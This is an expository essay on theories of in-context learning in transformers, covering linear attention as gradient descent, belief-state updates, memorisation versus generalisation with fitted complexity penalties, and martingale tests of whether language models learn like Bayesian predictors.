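With 16 noiseless examples in 8 dimensions, the best step is 1/25 and the error is 2.88, compared with 8 for always answering zero. The unrestricted optimum has no error, since 16 exact examples are more than enough to solve for 8 coefficients. Modeling the layer as an ideal Bayesian predictor would therefore badly underestimate its error, which can be calculated from its architecture. The same formula predicts how the layer should change with the data. If the noise has a variance of 5, for instance, a newly trained layer should take a step of 1/30 and have an error of 3.73.

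Ahn and colleagues derived the same step independently for the case without noise, and extended it to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. If the variance in direction i is λ_i, the best step in that direction is

η_i = 1 / ((n + 1)λ_i + Σ λ_k)

With 16 examples in two dimensions and variances of 4 and 1, the best step sizes are 1/73 and 1/22, respectively. The layer's step should therefore be about 3.3 times smaller in the direction with more variance, not four times smaller.

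Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear rule behind the answers with a random nonlinear one, such as a neural network of any depth with random Gaussian weights. The best linear attention layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model, though the step size may differ. This suggests that the layer behaves like linear regression because of its architecture, since the behaviour should have disappeared when the task changed if the linear task were the reason.

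### Summing or averaging the examples

The layer that Mahankali and colleagues analyse adds up the contributions of the examples. Ahn and colleagues divide the sum by n, the number of examples, which they say is "only for ease of notation". That is true as long as every sequence has the same number of examples, because the layer's weights can compensate for the division. The division makes a large difference if someone trains the layer on sequences of 16 examples and tests it on sequences of 64.

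With 64 examples instead of 16, the sum is about four times as large. A summing layer still multiplies the sum by 1/25, although the best step for 64 examples is 1/73, so its predictions are far too large. A layer that divides by the number of examples it receives takes a step of 1/100, which makes its predictions slightly too small.

| Predictor (8 dimensions, no noise) | Error with 16 examples | Error with 64 examples |
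|---|---|---|
| Always answers zero | 8 | 8 |
| Best summing layer for 16 examples | 2.88 | 26.8 |
| Best averaging layer for 16 examples | 2.88 | 1.5 |
| Best summing layer for 64 examples | 5.09 | 0.99 |
| Unrestricted optimum | 0 | 0 |

With more examples, the summing layer becomes worse than making no prediction, while the averaging layer improves. An analyst who described the network only as "one layer of linear attention with a width of nine" could explain either result afterwards. To predict the effect of longer inputs, the analyst has to specify beforehand whether the layer sums or averages.

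### What trained layers do

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained linear attention layers before anyone had proved what the optimum was. They first worked out by hand a set of weights that makes such a layer perform one gradient step. They then trained layers from small random weights on noiseless problems with 10 examples in 10 dimensions, and compared the trained layers with their construction.

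The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step, and almost the same predictions and implied coefficients. Mixing the trained weights with the constructed ones also left the loss unchanged, which would be unlikely if the two worked in different ways. The match held when von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the inputs, where a layer that had only learned to imitate gradient descent on familiar data could have failed.

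The experiment's inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, not Gaussian. The proof still applies because it requires only that swapping two coordinates or flipping the sign of one produces equally probable inputs. For these inputs, the same calculation gives a best step of 5/33, which reduces the error to about 49% of what always answering zero would produce. The experiment therefore tested a layer whose constrained optimum can be calculated without fitting anything to the layer's behaviour.

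However, Mahankali and colleagues set out to explain a known experimental result, so they knew which answer to look for and chose a similar set-up. This matters less than it would if their explanation had adjustable parts. Someone who knows that goalkeepers dive early can choose a utility function that makes diving early optimal, but Mahankali and colleagues had no such choice once they had fixed the layer, the loss and the data. If some other function had achieved a lower loss, their proof would have failed.

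Defenders of the account also cannot make the usual excuse here that training stopped short of the optimum. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved that a one-layer linear transformer reaches the global optimum under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. If a carefully trained layer had settled on a different prediction rule, that would have been strong evidence against the account.

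The proof does not cover ordinary transformers, which use softmax. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) relates softmax to linear attention by comparing the training of a softmax layer on a long input with that of a linear layer on an infinitely long one. With infinite input length, the linear layer reaches the unrestricted Bayesian optimum on linear regression. But the error given by the formula above goes to zero as n grows, so the architectural limit no longer causes the shortfall that makes short inputs a good test.

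### Adding layers

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, studied the same kind of regression with full transformers, including softmax, of up to 16 layers. They compared each trained network's predictions with those of several textbook methods, such as nearest neighbours, one gradient step, ridge regression and ordinary least squares, which finds the coefficients that best fit the examples. On noiseless problems in 8 dimensions, one-layer networks were closest to one gradient step, networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers matched least squares.

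This is a useful description of how behaviour changes with depth, but it is a weak test of constrained optimality. Some method on any list will be the closest, even if it fits poorly, and Akyürek and colleagues note that one gradient step approximates the one-layer networks poorly in absolute terms. The architecture also gave them no basis for predicting that four layers would produce ridge regression, so they could have described a different order of methods just as easily.

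"What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?" gives weights with which a transformer can perform a step of ridge regression, using a width that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. This construction shows only that such a width is sufficient. Trained networks came close to ridge regression with much smaller widths, 16 for 8 dimensions and 32 for 16 dimensions. An analyst who had treated the construction's width as the minimum would have predicted failures that did not occur.

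One experiment by Akyürek and colleagues tested a prediction that nobody could adjust. When the answers contain noise, the ideal predictor is ridge regression, with a penalty on large coefficients equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the coefficients. They varied both variances, and each time the penalty that best described the network was the ideal one. But they used a large network, so the result supports an account in which resource limits make no difference.

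Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derived what depth should do instead of reading it off trained networks. They analysed stacks of L linear attention layers with shared weights, in the limit where the numbers of examples and dimensions are both large. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, training makes the stack perform L gradient steps with the best common step size. The share of the error that remains is

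min over γ of the average of (1 − γλ/L)^(2L)

λ is the variance of a sequence's examples in one direction, and the average is over all directions. This variance differs between directions by chance, though the underlying distribution is the same in all of them. Each layer multiplies the error in a direction by 1 − γλ/L, so no single step size suits every direction, and extra layers help to even out the differences.

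With twice as many examples as dimensions, the formula gives a remaining error of 1/3 for one layer and 5/27, or about 19%, for two layers. The error approaches zero as the number of layers grows. Bordelon and colleagues trained networks in 32 dimensions to compare with the formula, which uses no quantities taken from those networks, and the networks' final losses agreed well with the theory at different depths and numbers of examples.

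For one layer, the published paper gives the square of 1/(1 + α), where α is the number of examples per dimension. That would be 1/9 instead of 1/3. However, the paper's general formula gives 1/(1 + α) without the square, and so does the error formula for one layer when n and d are large. Such a slip is easy to find because the formula has no free parameter that could be adjusted to fit either figure.

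Sharing weights between layers also changes the optimum. If two layers can take steps of different sizes, the remaining error falls from 5/27 (about 19%) to 1/7 (about 14%). Even this may not be the best that two layers can do. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks of linear attention outperformed plain gradient descent because their layers also transformed the inputs, which made the next step more effective. This result would have refuted a claim that plain gradient descent is the constrained optimum for several layers.

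Bordelon and colleagues' theory also predicts when depth should not help. Suppose the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and this pattern is the same in every sequence. One layer can store the pattern in its weights and correct for it, so with very long inputs a single layer does as well as a deep stack. If the pattern changes from sequence to sequence, the weights cannot store it, and deeper stacks do better even with unlimited examples. The trained networks matched both predictions. The theory also predicts that networks trained on a fixed pattern will do worse when the pattern changes, and they did. An explanation that attributed a network's errors only to having too few layers would not yield these predictions, because whether one layer is enough depends on the training data.

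For changing patterns, Bordelon and colleagues derive how the loss should depend on training time t, width N, depth L and the number of examples P, if both the variances and the importance of the directions fall off as power laws:

loss ≈ c_t · t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_N · N^(−νβ) + c_L · L^(−β) + c_P · P^(−νβ)

The exponents ν and β both come from the data. ν describes how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, and β how much of the task depends on the directions with little variance. If β is 1, doubling the number of layers should halve the third term. The formula describes what happens when one resource is limited and the others are practically unlimited. It also implies that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best depth grows as the width to the power ν. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the losses of real language models and had to estimate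 the depth exponent from those losses.

The time exponent depends on how the layer represents its weights. The formula above treats several weight matrices as one. When Bordelon and colleagues let training adjust the matrices separately, as it does in a real network, the exponent for β = 1 changed from 1/3 to 5/7, while the depth exponent stayed the same. Trained linear networks followed the revised prediction closely. Depth also helped in networks with softmax, but for these the theory predicts only the general pattern, not the numbers.

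### Belief states in a one-layer transformer

A second derivation concerns an ordinary transformer layer with softmax. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer networks of width 64 to predict the output of a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. Their process has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two tokens, each equally likely.

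To predict the next token, an ideal observer tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Suppose x is 0.15 and α is 0.6. Before any token, each state has a probability of one third. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the state that matches A to 60% after one A, 73% after two, and 79% after three. Any belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one of the three states. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

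Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated this fractal from the process alone and then looked for it in a trained transformer. They found a two-dimensional projection of the 64 numbers in the final layer in which the points for different sequences formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, so the projection had not imposed the expected shape on the data.

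That was a severe test of whether the network represents ideal beliefs, but it involved no resource limit. It also tested more than optimality, because an optimal network does not have to store its beliefs in a form that a linear projection can recover. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts a different process perfectly, although no such projection recovers its belief states. The method is also hard to extend, because calculating the belief states becomes intractable for large processes and long inputs.

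Piotrowski and colleagues asked how a single attention layer could arrive at these beliefs. Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, and how far the second A should move the belief depends on what the observer believed after the first. Attention handles all the tokens at once, and in a single layer each one can add only a contribution of its own. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore proposed a restricted update, in which each token changes the belief as if it were the only one:

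belief now = π + Σ [P(state now | token s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any token, one third for each state, and the sum runs over the tokens s seen so far. Two As now give 75% and three give 83%, slightly more than Bayes' rule gives, because this formula ignores that neighbouring tokens carry some of the same information.

The process determines how much influence older tokens should have. If the probability of a state is p at one step, it is (1 − 2x)p + x(1 − p) at the next, so its distance from one third is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. A token n steps back should therefore have (1 − 3x)^n times the influence of the current one. With x = 0.15, this gives 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 for the three preceding tokens. The attention weights in the trained network decayed in almost exactly this way and depended very little on which tokens were in the sequence.

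Piotrowski and colleagues had inspected the attention weights first, though, and used their decay to build the account. They noticed that the weights decayed at roughly this rate, saw the connection with the process, and then assumed that attention carries out the restricted update. From this assumption, they derived further relations between the attention weights, each token's contribution, and the list of numbers that represents each token before attention. For instance, contributions from the same token should all point in the same direction, and a token whose successor gives it more attention should make a proportionally smaller contribution. The network satisfied these relations, except that the initial lists of numbers for the first two positions in a sequence lay along the predicted line but had the opposite sign. Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

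The fit also depends on α. When α is between 0.2 and 0.6, the restricted update closely matches the pattern that the network forms after attention, and the match gradually worsens outside this range. We would expect this from an approximation that treats tokens separately. When α is one third, the tokens carry no information about the state, and near that value each one carries so little that ignoring the overlap between them causes little error. A later block in the same layer, which transforms each position separately, turns the pattern into something close to the ideal fractal, but Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive how it does so.

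They also did not prove that the restricted update is the best the architecture allows. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the additive rule of this kind with the smallest average squared error would multiply a token's influence by about 0.47 per step, not 0.55, to correct for some of the double counting. The best attention weights could be different again, because the network minimises a different loss and its later block can make corrections. Unless those weights are calculated, the close match at 0.55 is good evidence about how the network works, but not that it reached its constrained optimum.

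The number of attention heads provides a better test. If x is greater than one third, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, the process leaves its state at every step, so an A one step back is evidence against the matching state now, while an A two steps back is evidence for it. The influences of the last three tokens, starting with the most recent, should be −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. One head cannot produce this pattern, because softmax makes all its weights positive and a token's contribution therefore points in the same direction at every distance. Two heads can produce it if one adds the positive contributions and the other adds the negative ones.

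As predicted, networks with one head did worse when x was above one third and formed an incomplete pattern. Networks that Piotrowski and colleagues trained with a second head formed the predicted pattern, with the two heads pushing in opposite directions. The threshold of one third comes entirely from the process and the fact that softmax weights cannot be negative. It does not depend on the restricted update being optimal, since any good predictor has to treat tokens at odd and even distances differently. A general benefit from extra heads would not explain the threshold, because one head was enough to produce the predicted pattern at x = 0.15.

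## Accounts whose limits are fitted to the network's behaviour

When nobody can calculate the best that an architecture can do, an analyst can still write a formula for the effect of a limit and fit its few free parameters to trained networks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* to explain why some transformers memorise their training tasks while others learn a method that also works on new tasks. They present the account as rational analysis with computational constraints.

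### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers in three settings, each with a fixed number of training tasks, D, between 4 and 4,096. The first is a version of the urn task, where each task is an urn with its own mix of colours. The second is a version of linear regression from examples, where each task is a list of coefficients. The third is classification, where each task is an item with one of two labels. The network receives a series of noisy items with their labels, then a noisy version of one of those items, and has to supply its label.

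They compared the networks with two ideal predictors, neither of which has free parameters. The memorising predictor is given the D training tasks and uses Bayes' rule to compute how likely it is that each one produced the sequence. The generalising predictor is given only the wider distribution from which the experimenters drew the tasks. If five of 12 balls drawn from an urn with eight colours were red, it gives the next ball a probability of (5 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 30%, of being red, whichever urns were in the training set. For regression it is ridge regression, and for classification it copies the labels of the items in the sequence that best match the last item.

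The memorising predictor almost always has the lower training loss, because every training sequence comes from one of the D tasks. A network that generalises therefore scores worse in training than it could, and anyone who calls it optimal has to specify which limit prevents it from reaching the lower loss.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had already found such networks. With up to about 64 regression tasks, their eight-layer transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. They then gave the network two and four times as many training sequences from the same tasks. The extra training moved the network away from ridge regression when there were between about 1,000 and 16,000 tasks, but closer to it when there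 were about 33,000 or more. Raventós and colleagues inferred that above a threshold number of tasks, more training on old tasks makes a network better at new ones.

Other researchers found that a network can also switch during training. With an intermediate number of tasks, it generalises at first and memorises later.

### A penalty on complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's prediction as a weighted average of the two ideal predictions. They calculate the weight p of the memorising predictor as if training were Bayesian inference between two hypotheses. The formula has two terms because Bayes' rule, written in logarithms, adds the evidence from the data to the prior odds.

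The evidence for the memorising predictor depends on ΔL, the amount by which its average loss on the training data is lower than the other predictor's. An ideal learner would gain ΔL of evidence at every step. Neural networks learn more slowly, and their excess loss typically falls as a power of training time, N^(−α). Wurgaft and colleagues therefore count the Nth step as a fraction of a step, proportional to N^(−α). These fractions add up to γN^(1−α) effective steps, where γ combines the constants.

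The prior odds favour simple predictors. In algorithmic information theory, a predictor whose shortest program has K bits gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K). Wurgaft and colleagues replace K with K^β to allow for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. The log-odds of memorising (M) over generalising (G) are then

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

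and p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

No general method can find the shortest program, so they estimate K by compressing files. For each predictor, they take the Python code and any stored numbers it needs, compress them with four standard compression tools, and keep the smallest result. The memorising predictor needs a table of all its tasks, so its file grows with D, while the generalising predictor's file does not.

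The loss difference and the file sizes do not depend on the trained network. The other three quantities, α, β and γ, are free parameters. In the derivation, γ depends on a predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with D. Wurgaft and colleagues nevertheless fit γ as a single constant.

The switch from generalising to memorising comes when η is zero, which gives

N* = [log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

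If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio of complexity to loss difference quadruples the switching time. If the complexity term is 100, ΔL is 0.5 and γ is 1, the network switches after 200², or 40,000, steps. With more tasks, the memorising predictor becomes more complex and its advantage shrinks. If the complexity term rises to 200 and ΔL falls to 0.25, the network switches after 800², or 640,000, steps. Someone who stopped training at 100,000 steps would see the first network memorise and the second generalise, and might conclude that a threshold lay between them.

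Wurgaft and colleagues think that the threshold Raventós and colleagues found is a delay of this kind. In regression networks that still generalised after 100,000 steps, they found that the predictions had moved closer to both ideal predictors during training, but faster towards the memorising one. Movement towards ridge regression is therefore compatible with an eventual switch to memorising, but does not show that the switch would happen. Raventós and colleagues had trained a smaller network four times as long without any change in its threshold. Above the threshold, its learning curves closely resembled those of a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

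### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with different widths, sequence lengths and numbers of dimensions or colours, producing 72 maps of behaviour. Each map covers 11 networks, trained on different numbers of tasks and observed at many points in training. The formula's predictions matched the networks' closely, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. The calculated weight p correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' measured position between the two predictors, which they had not used in the fitting.

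Three parameters are few for a whole map, since an earlier method that fitted the weight separately at every point would need more than 900. However, Wurgaft and colleagues make this comparison for each combination of width, sequence length and dimension, and report that β changes with width. They therefore seem to have refitted the parameters for each map, giving up to 216 fitted values.

The formula was fitted to 80% of the points in a map, and the other 20% were held out. The held-out points differ from the fitted ones only in training time and number of tasks, so they test whether the formula can fill gaps within a map, but not whether it can predict behaviour at a new width or sequence length.

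Part of the good fit is due to the two ideal predictors. Wherever a network closely matches one of them, any formula that puts the boundary in roughly the right place will do well. Wurgaft and colleagues also removed each free parameter in turn. Without β, the penalty on complexity was much too strong, and without α, the formula predicted that the networks would memorise much sooner than they did. These comparisons show that the parameters are useful, but a formula with fewer parameters will usually fit worse. A harder test would be to compare their formula with one that has three free parameters and no theory behind it, such as one in which the log-odds rise with the logarithm of N and fall with the logarithm of D.

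Two other choices depended on the networks' behaviour. Early in training, a network resembles neither predictor, so Wurgaft and colleagues applied the formula only once a mixture of the two fit well enough. They set a stricter cut-off for regression than for the other settings. The formula failed in three classification conditions, where networks trained on few tasks memorised more than it predicted. They suggest that memorising a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying a label from the sequence, although the two programs compress to about the same size. In these three conditions only, they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, which produced a good fit. They report this openly and their explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for the factor of five is that it improves the fit.

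Wurgaft and colleagues also derived new predictions and tested them in the urn setting. The formula implies that a network's approach to the memorising predictor should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). The networks' behaviour did follow such curves, but each curve had three fitted parameters of its own. The formula also implies that behaviour should change rapidly near the switch. Their test of this could hardly have failed, because they ran it on the fitted curves, and any S-shaped curve is steepest around its middle.

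They also made a more informative prediction, that the switching time would grow faster than the number of urns. The formula alone does not guarantee this. If the memorising file grows in proportion to D while ΔL stays constant, then with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4 the switching time eventually grows only as D^0.8. The prediction therefore depends on the fitted parameters and on how quickly ΔL shrinks. To find late switches, they trained networks on 256 and 512 urns for 2 million and 10 million steps. The observed times grew faster than the number of urns and mostly agreed with the formula, but the last two switches came later than predicted.

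Wurgaft and colleagues attribute these misses to the training procedure. With a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, some networks stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula implies that they should move completely from one to the other. Gradually lowering the rate helped, but less so in long runs. In regression, lowering the rate worked when it had first been built up over 500 steps, but failed when the build-up took 5,000. Whether a network follows the predicted course can therefore depend on a detail of training that the formula leaves out.

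Raventós and colleagues had measured when a network comes closest to ridge regression before moving away. This time grew only as about the 0.47th power of the number of tasks, up to roughly 1,000 tasks. That is consistent with the faster growth of the switching time, because a network can start to move away early and take a long time to get halfway. But the formula can't explain the earlier result. Under the formula, the weight on memorising rises from the start, so the moment of closest approach depends on the early period that Wurgaft and colleagues exclude.

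### Width as a fitted penalty

In each layer, Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the block that processes every position separately. The main experiments used widths of 32, 256 and 512. These widths are known exactly, but none of them appears in the formula. Wider networks memorised more, and when Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula at each width, they found that β fell exponentially as width increased. They suggest that larger networks may penalise complexity less.

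| Part of the account | How Wurgaft and colleagues obtained it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The two predictors | Calculated from the tasks | Fixed without the network |
| Loss difference | Calculated from the two predictors | Fixed without the network |
| File sizes | Compressed code and data | Fixed without the network, apart from the factor of five |
| α, β and γ | Fitted to the network's predictions | Free parameters |
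| Held-out points in a map | Calculated from the fitted formula | Predicted |
| Effect of width | Read from the fitted values of β | Accommodated |

If wider networks had memorised less, the same procedure would have given a β that rises with width, and an analyst could have concluded that larger networks penalise complexity more. Small changes in β can also explain large changes in behaviour. If the two files compress to 10,000 and 3,000 bits, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the complexity term from about 31 to about 11, and with α at 0.5 the switch comes almost nine times sooner.

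The trend probably does not continue indefinitely. If β fell to zero, the penalty would disappear and very wide networks would memorise from the start. Raventós and colleagues found that widening their small network raised the threshold number of tasks, as a weaker penalty would, but widening their larger network had no effect. They varied the network's main width, not the width of this block, so the comparison is only suggestive.

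An analyst could turn the width effect into a prediction by fitting a law for β at some widths and using it to predict β at others. If β is 0.5 at a width of 64 and 0.4 at a width of 128, an exponential decline implies 0.256 at a width of 256. The analyst could calculate the whole map for that width, including every switching time, before anyone trained the networks. α and γ would have to stay fixed or follow laws of their own, because refitting them could hide an error in the predicted β.

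A successful forecast would make the known width useful, but would not show that width is the limit that makes generalising optimal. The account's two computational constraints, slow learning and a bias towards simple solutions, describe how training behaves and are not part of the network's specification or its training loss. A network that is wide enough to memorise but still generalises has not reached the constrained optimum for its width. It is optimal only if the simplicity bias counts as part of the problem, and Wurgaft and colleagues infer the strength of that bias from the behaviour they want to explain.

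### Measuring complexity in the trained network

File size takes no account of the architecture, which Wurgaft and colleagues regard as a crucial limitation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures complexity in the network itself. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the regression task and estimated the local learning coefficient, which depends on how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. If many small changes leave the loss almost the same, the coefficient is low. It can be read as the number of parameters the solution effectively uses.

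Their explanation comes from a theory of Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. After n samples, the log-odds of memorising over generalising are approximately

n · Δℓ − Δc · log n

Here Δℓ is the loss advantage of memorising and Δc is its extra complexity, measured by the coefficient. If Δℓ is 0.01 and Δc is 20, the odds are even at about 20,000 samples. Halving the loss advantage slightly more than doubles that number, to about 43,000. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, with α at 0.5, the same change would quadruple the switching time.

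This difference could be used to test the two formulas against each other, but Carroll and colleagues do not equate training steps with Bayesian samples, and they derive only a qualitative pattern. A network trained on few tasks should memorise directly. One trained on an intermediate number should first approach ridge regression and then memorise, and one trained on many should still be generalising when training ends. Their networks followed this pattern. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression before memorising, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression.

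Earlier experiments had already shown most of this pattern, so the measured complexity is the more important evidence. Carroll and colleagues did not fit it to the networks' predictions, so it could have contradicted the explanation. As expected, the coefficient of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of the generalising networks at around the point where the detours began. Above 32 tasks, however, it unexpectedly stopped rising, which partly contradicts the explanation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have memorised incompletely.

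The coefficient is of limited use for forecasting. The ideal predictors have no weights, so Carroll and colleagues could measure the coefficient only in networks that had finished training. The theory also implies that every generalising network should eventually memorise, but networks trained on many tasks did not. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible explanations, which are limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference. Adding any of the first three as an auxiliary assumption would save the theory, but Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion.

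### The same switch without a fitted penalty

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain the switch in the urn setting without fitting anything. They calculate how well an ideal learner could know D urns with K colours after a training set of N sequences, each with T draws. On average, its loss exceeds that of the memorising predictor by about

D(K − 1) / (2NT)

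With 512 urns and 32 colours, the learner has to estimate 15,872 probabilities. To reduce the excess to 0.05, it needs ten draws for each probability, or 1,240 sequences of 128 draws. The generalising predictor is easier to learn because it depends almost linearly on the colour counts, so a learner can represent it with K² numbers, here 1,024, however many urns there are. With enough urns, the learner therefore generalises before it memorises. Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers with different values of D, K, T and N, and memorising and generalising both appeared at about the predicted amounts of data.

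The theory assumes a network that can represent both predictors, but it doesn't model width, depth or a penalty on complexity. A switch from generalising to memorising is therefore weak evidence that a network is short of resources, because a shortage of data can also cause the switch.

For regression, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the generalising solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one. They analysed kernel regression, a simpler method that uses fixed features of the input and learns simple polynomial patterns before complicated ones. Patterns up to degree three already give something close to ridge regression, and higher-degree patterns then pull predictions towards the training tasks. Their theory reproduces the switch from generalising to memorising without fitting a curve to the course of training.

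Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on tasks whose distribution had less of the fine structure that the higher patterns depend on. These networks memorised much later, although the number of tasks was the same. Tables with equal numbers of tasks should compress to similar sizes, so Wurgaft and colleagues would probably have to explain the delay by a smaller loss difference. Because that difference can be calculated from the tasks, the experiment could test their formula with α, β and γ already fixed.

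### A ceiling above every result

A fitted limit can also be a ceiling on performance. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 54 transformers with 3 to 48 layers on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The networks learned to write out a search, including dead ends and returns to earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues assume that a network can handle search trees only up to a depth that is some multiple of its number of layers, and that it does no better than guessing on deeper ones. Earlier theorists had proved that a transformer of fixed size cannot handle unlimited nesting, but the proportional rule is an added assumption.

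To compare the theory with the results on one test set, they drew this ceiling for a network with L layers:

highest accuracy = 0.538 − 0.035 · e^(−0.15L)

The three numbers were chosen so that the curve would lie above all 54 networks in the experiment, so none of them could have contradicted it. The curve is also almost flat, rising from 51.6% for three layers to 53.8% for 48.

The depth limit would allow a sufficiently deep network to be right almost every time, so the 53.8% does not come from that limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this number reflects other sources of failure, including the 512-token limit on each written search. Even the example searches the networks learned from reach the target within that length on only 46% to 49% of the test problems.

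There is little sign that depth limited these networks. In the test set for which Zhang and colleagues drew the ceiling, the example search trees are at most three levels deep. If each layer can handle one level, even a three-layer network is deep enough. Doubling the width of the 12-layer networks changed the best accuracy only from 53.15% to 52.95%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that width does not raise the ceiling. This comparison does not depend on the fitted curve. But the best accuracies with 12, 24 and 48 layers were also within one percentage point, so extra depth made little difference either.

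A test of the depth limit would need much deeper trees. An analyst could train networks with three and six layers, estimate how many tree levels each layer can handle, and predict the tree depth at which a 12-layer network should begin to fail.

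## When a network departs from the predicted optimum

An analyst might predict the search depth at which a 12-layer network should begin to fail, then find that it fails at a much shallower depth. The analyst can give up the constrained-optimality explanation, revise it, or blame an auxiliary assumption, such as that training found the best weights. Research on transformers includes examples of all three responses.

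### A property that holds for every prior

Bowers and Davis complained that a modeller can choose the prior after seeing the behaviour. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided this problem by testing a property that every Bayesian learner has, whatever its prior, when the order of the data doesn't matter.

Suppose a learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely and has seen two heads and one tail. Bayes' rule gives the next flip a 3/5, or 60%, chance of being heads. Now the learner makes up the next flip, using its own probabilities, before predicting the one after. If the made-up flip is heads, the estimate rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, the estimate falls to 3/6. On average the estimate is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, which is still 60%. A made-up flip contains no information about the coin, so it cannot shift the estimate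 on average. In general, for observations z_1 to z_n and every k ≥ 1:

P(z_(n+1) = z | z_1, …, z_n) = P(z_(n+k) = z | z_1, …, z_n)

This is the martingale property, named after martingales, sequences whose expected next value always equals the current one. A different prior would change the 60% but not the equality. Bruno de Finetti proved that any predictor that ignores the order of its data is equivalent to a Bayesian learner with some prior over a hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. All such predictors have the martingale property, so violating it rules out every prior.

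The property also matters in practice. A drug company with results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial might use a language model to generate the rest. If the model violates the property, its confidence in the drug could increase based only on results it generated itself.

Passing the test is weak evidence for Bayesian learning, because a predictor that outputs "60%" after every flip, regardless of the results, also passes. Falck and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models' uncertainty decreased with more data.

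### Three experiments on older language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which newer models have long since surpassed. They used three kinds of data: flips of coins that land heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and records of imaginary patients, who had a 70% chance of a diagnosis if they had a fever and a 30% chance otherwise. They told the models in the prompts that the observations were independent and came from the same source.

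In the coin and number experiments, each model received 20, 50 or 100 observations and continued the sequence 200 times. One test statistic was the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half. If 48% of the flips in the first half were heads and 56% in the second, the statistic would be −0.08, while a Bayesian learner's would differ from zero only by chance. Another statistic measured whether a head affected the next flip more than later ones. For a Bayesian learner, a head is equally good evidence about every flip that follows.

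Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a Bayesian learner to see how far chance alone could move each statistic. Replacing an even prior with a strongly lopsided one changed this range by only about 0.0001.

With 50 coin flips and continuations half that length, most models stayed within the range, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations became more common when the continuations were twice as long as the data. When they were ten times as long, the two models still tested, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, drifted strongly towards one side of the coin.

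The models did worse with numbers. After 100 draws from a bell curve centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 violated the property. GPT-3.5 failed in another way, producing numbers with a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian learner who knows that the variance is 1 should produce numbers with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the centre adds to the spread. In the patient experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

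The uncertainty check used the spread of each model's continuations, which should shrink with the square root of the number of observed flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank too slowly. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. A very strong prior close to the true bias could explain this overconfidence, but it would also have kept the spread small later.

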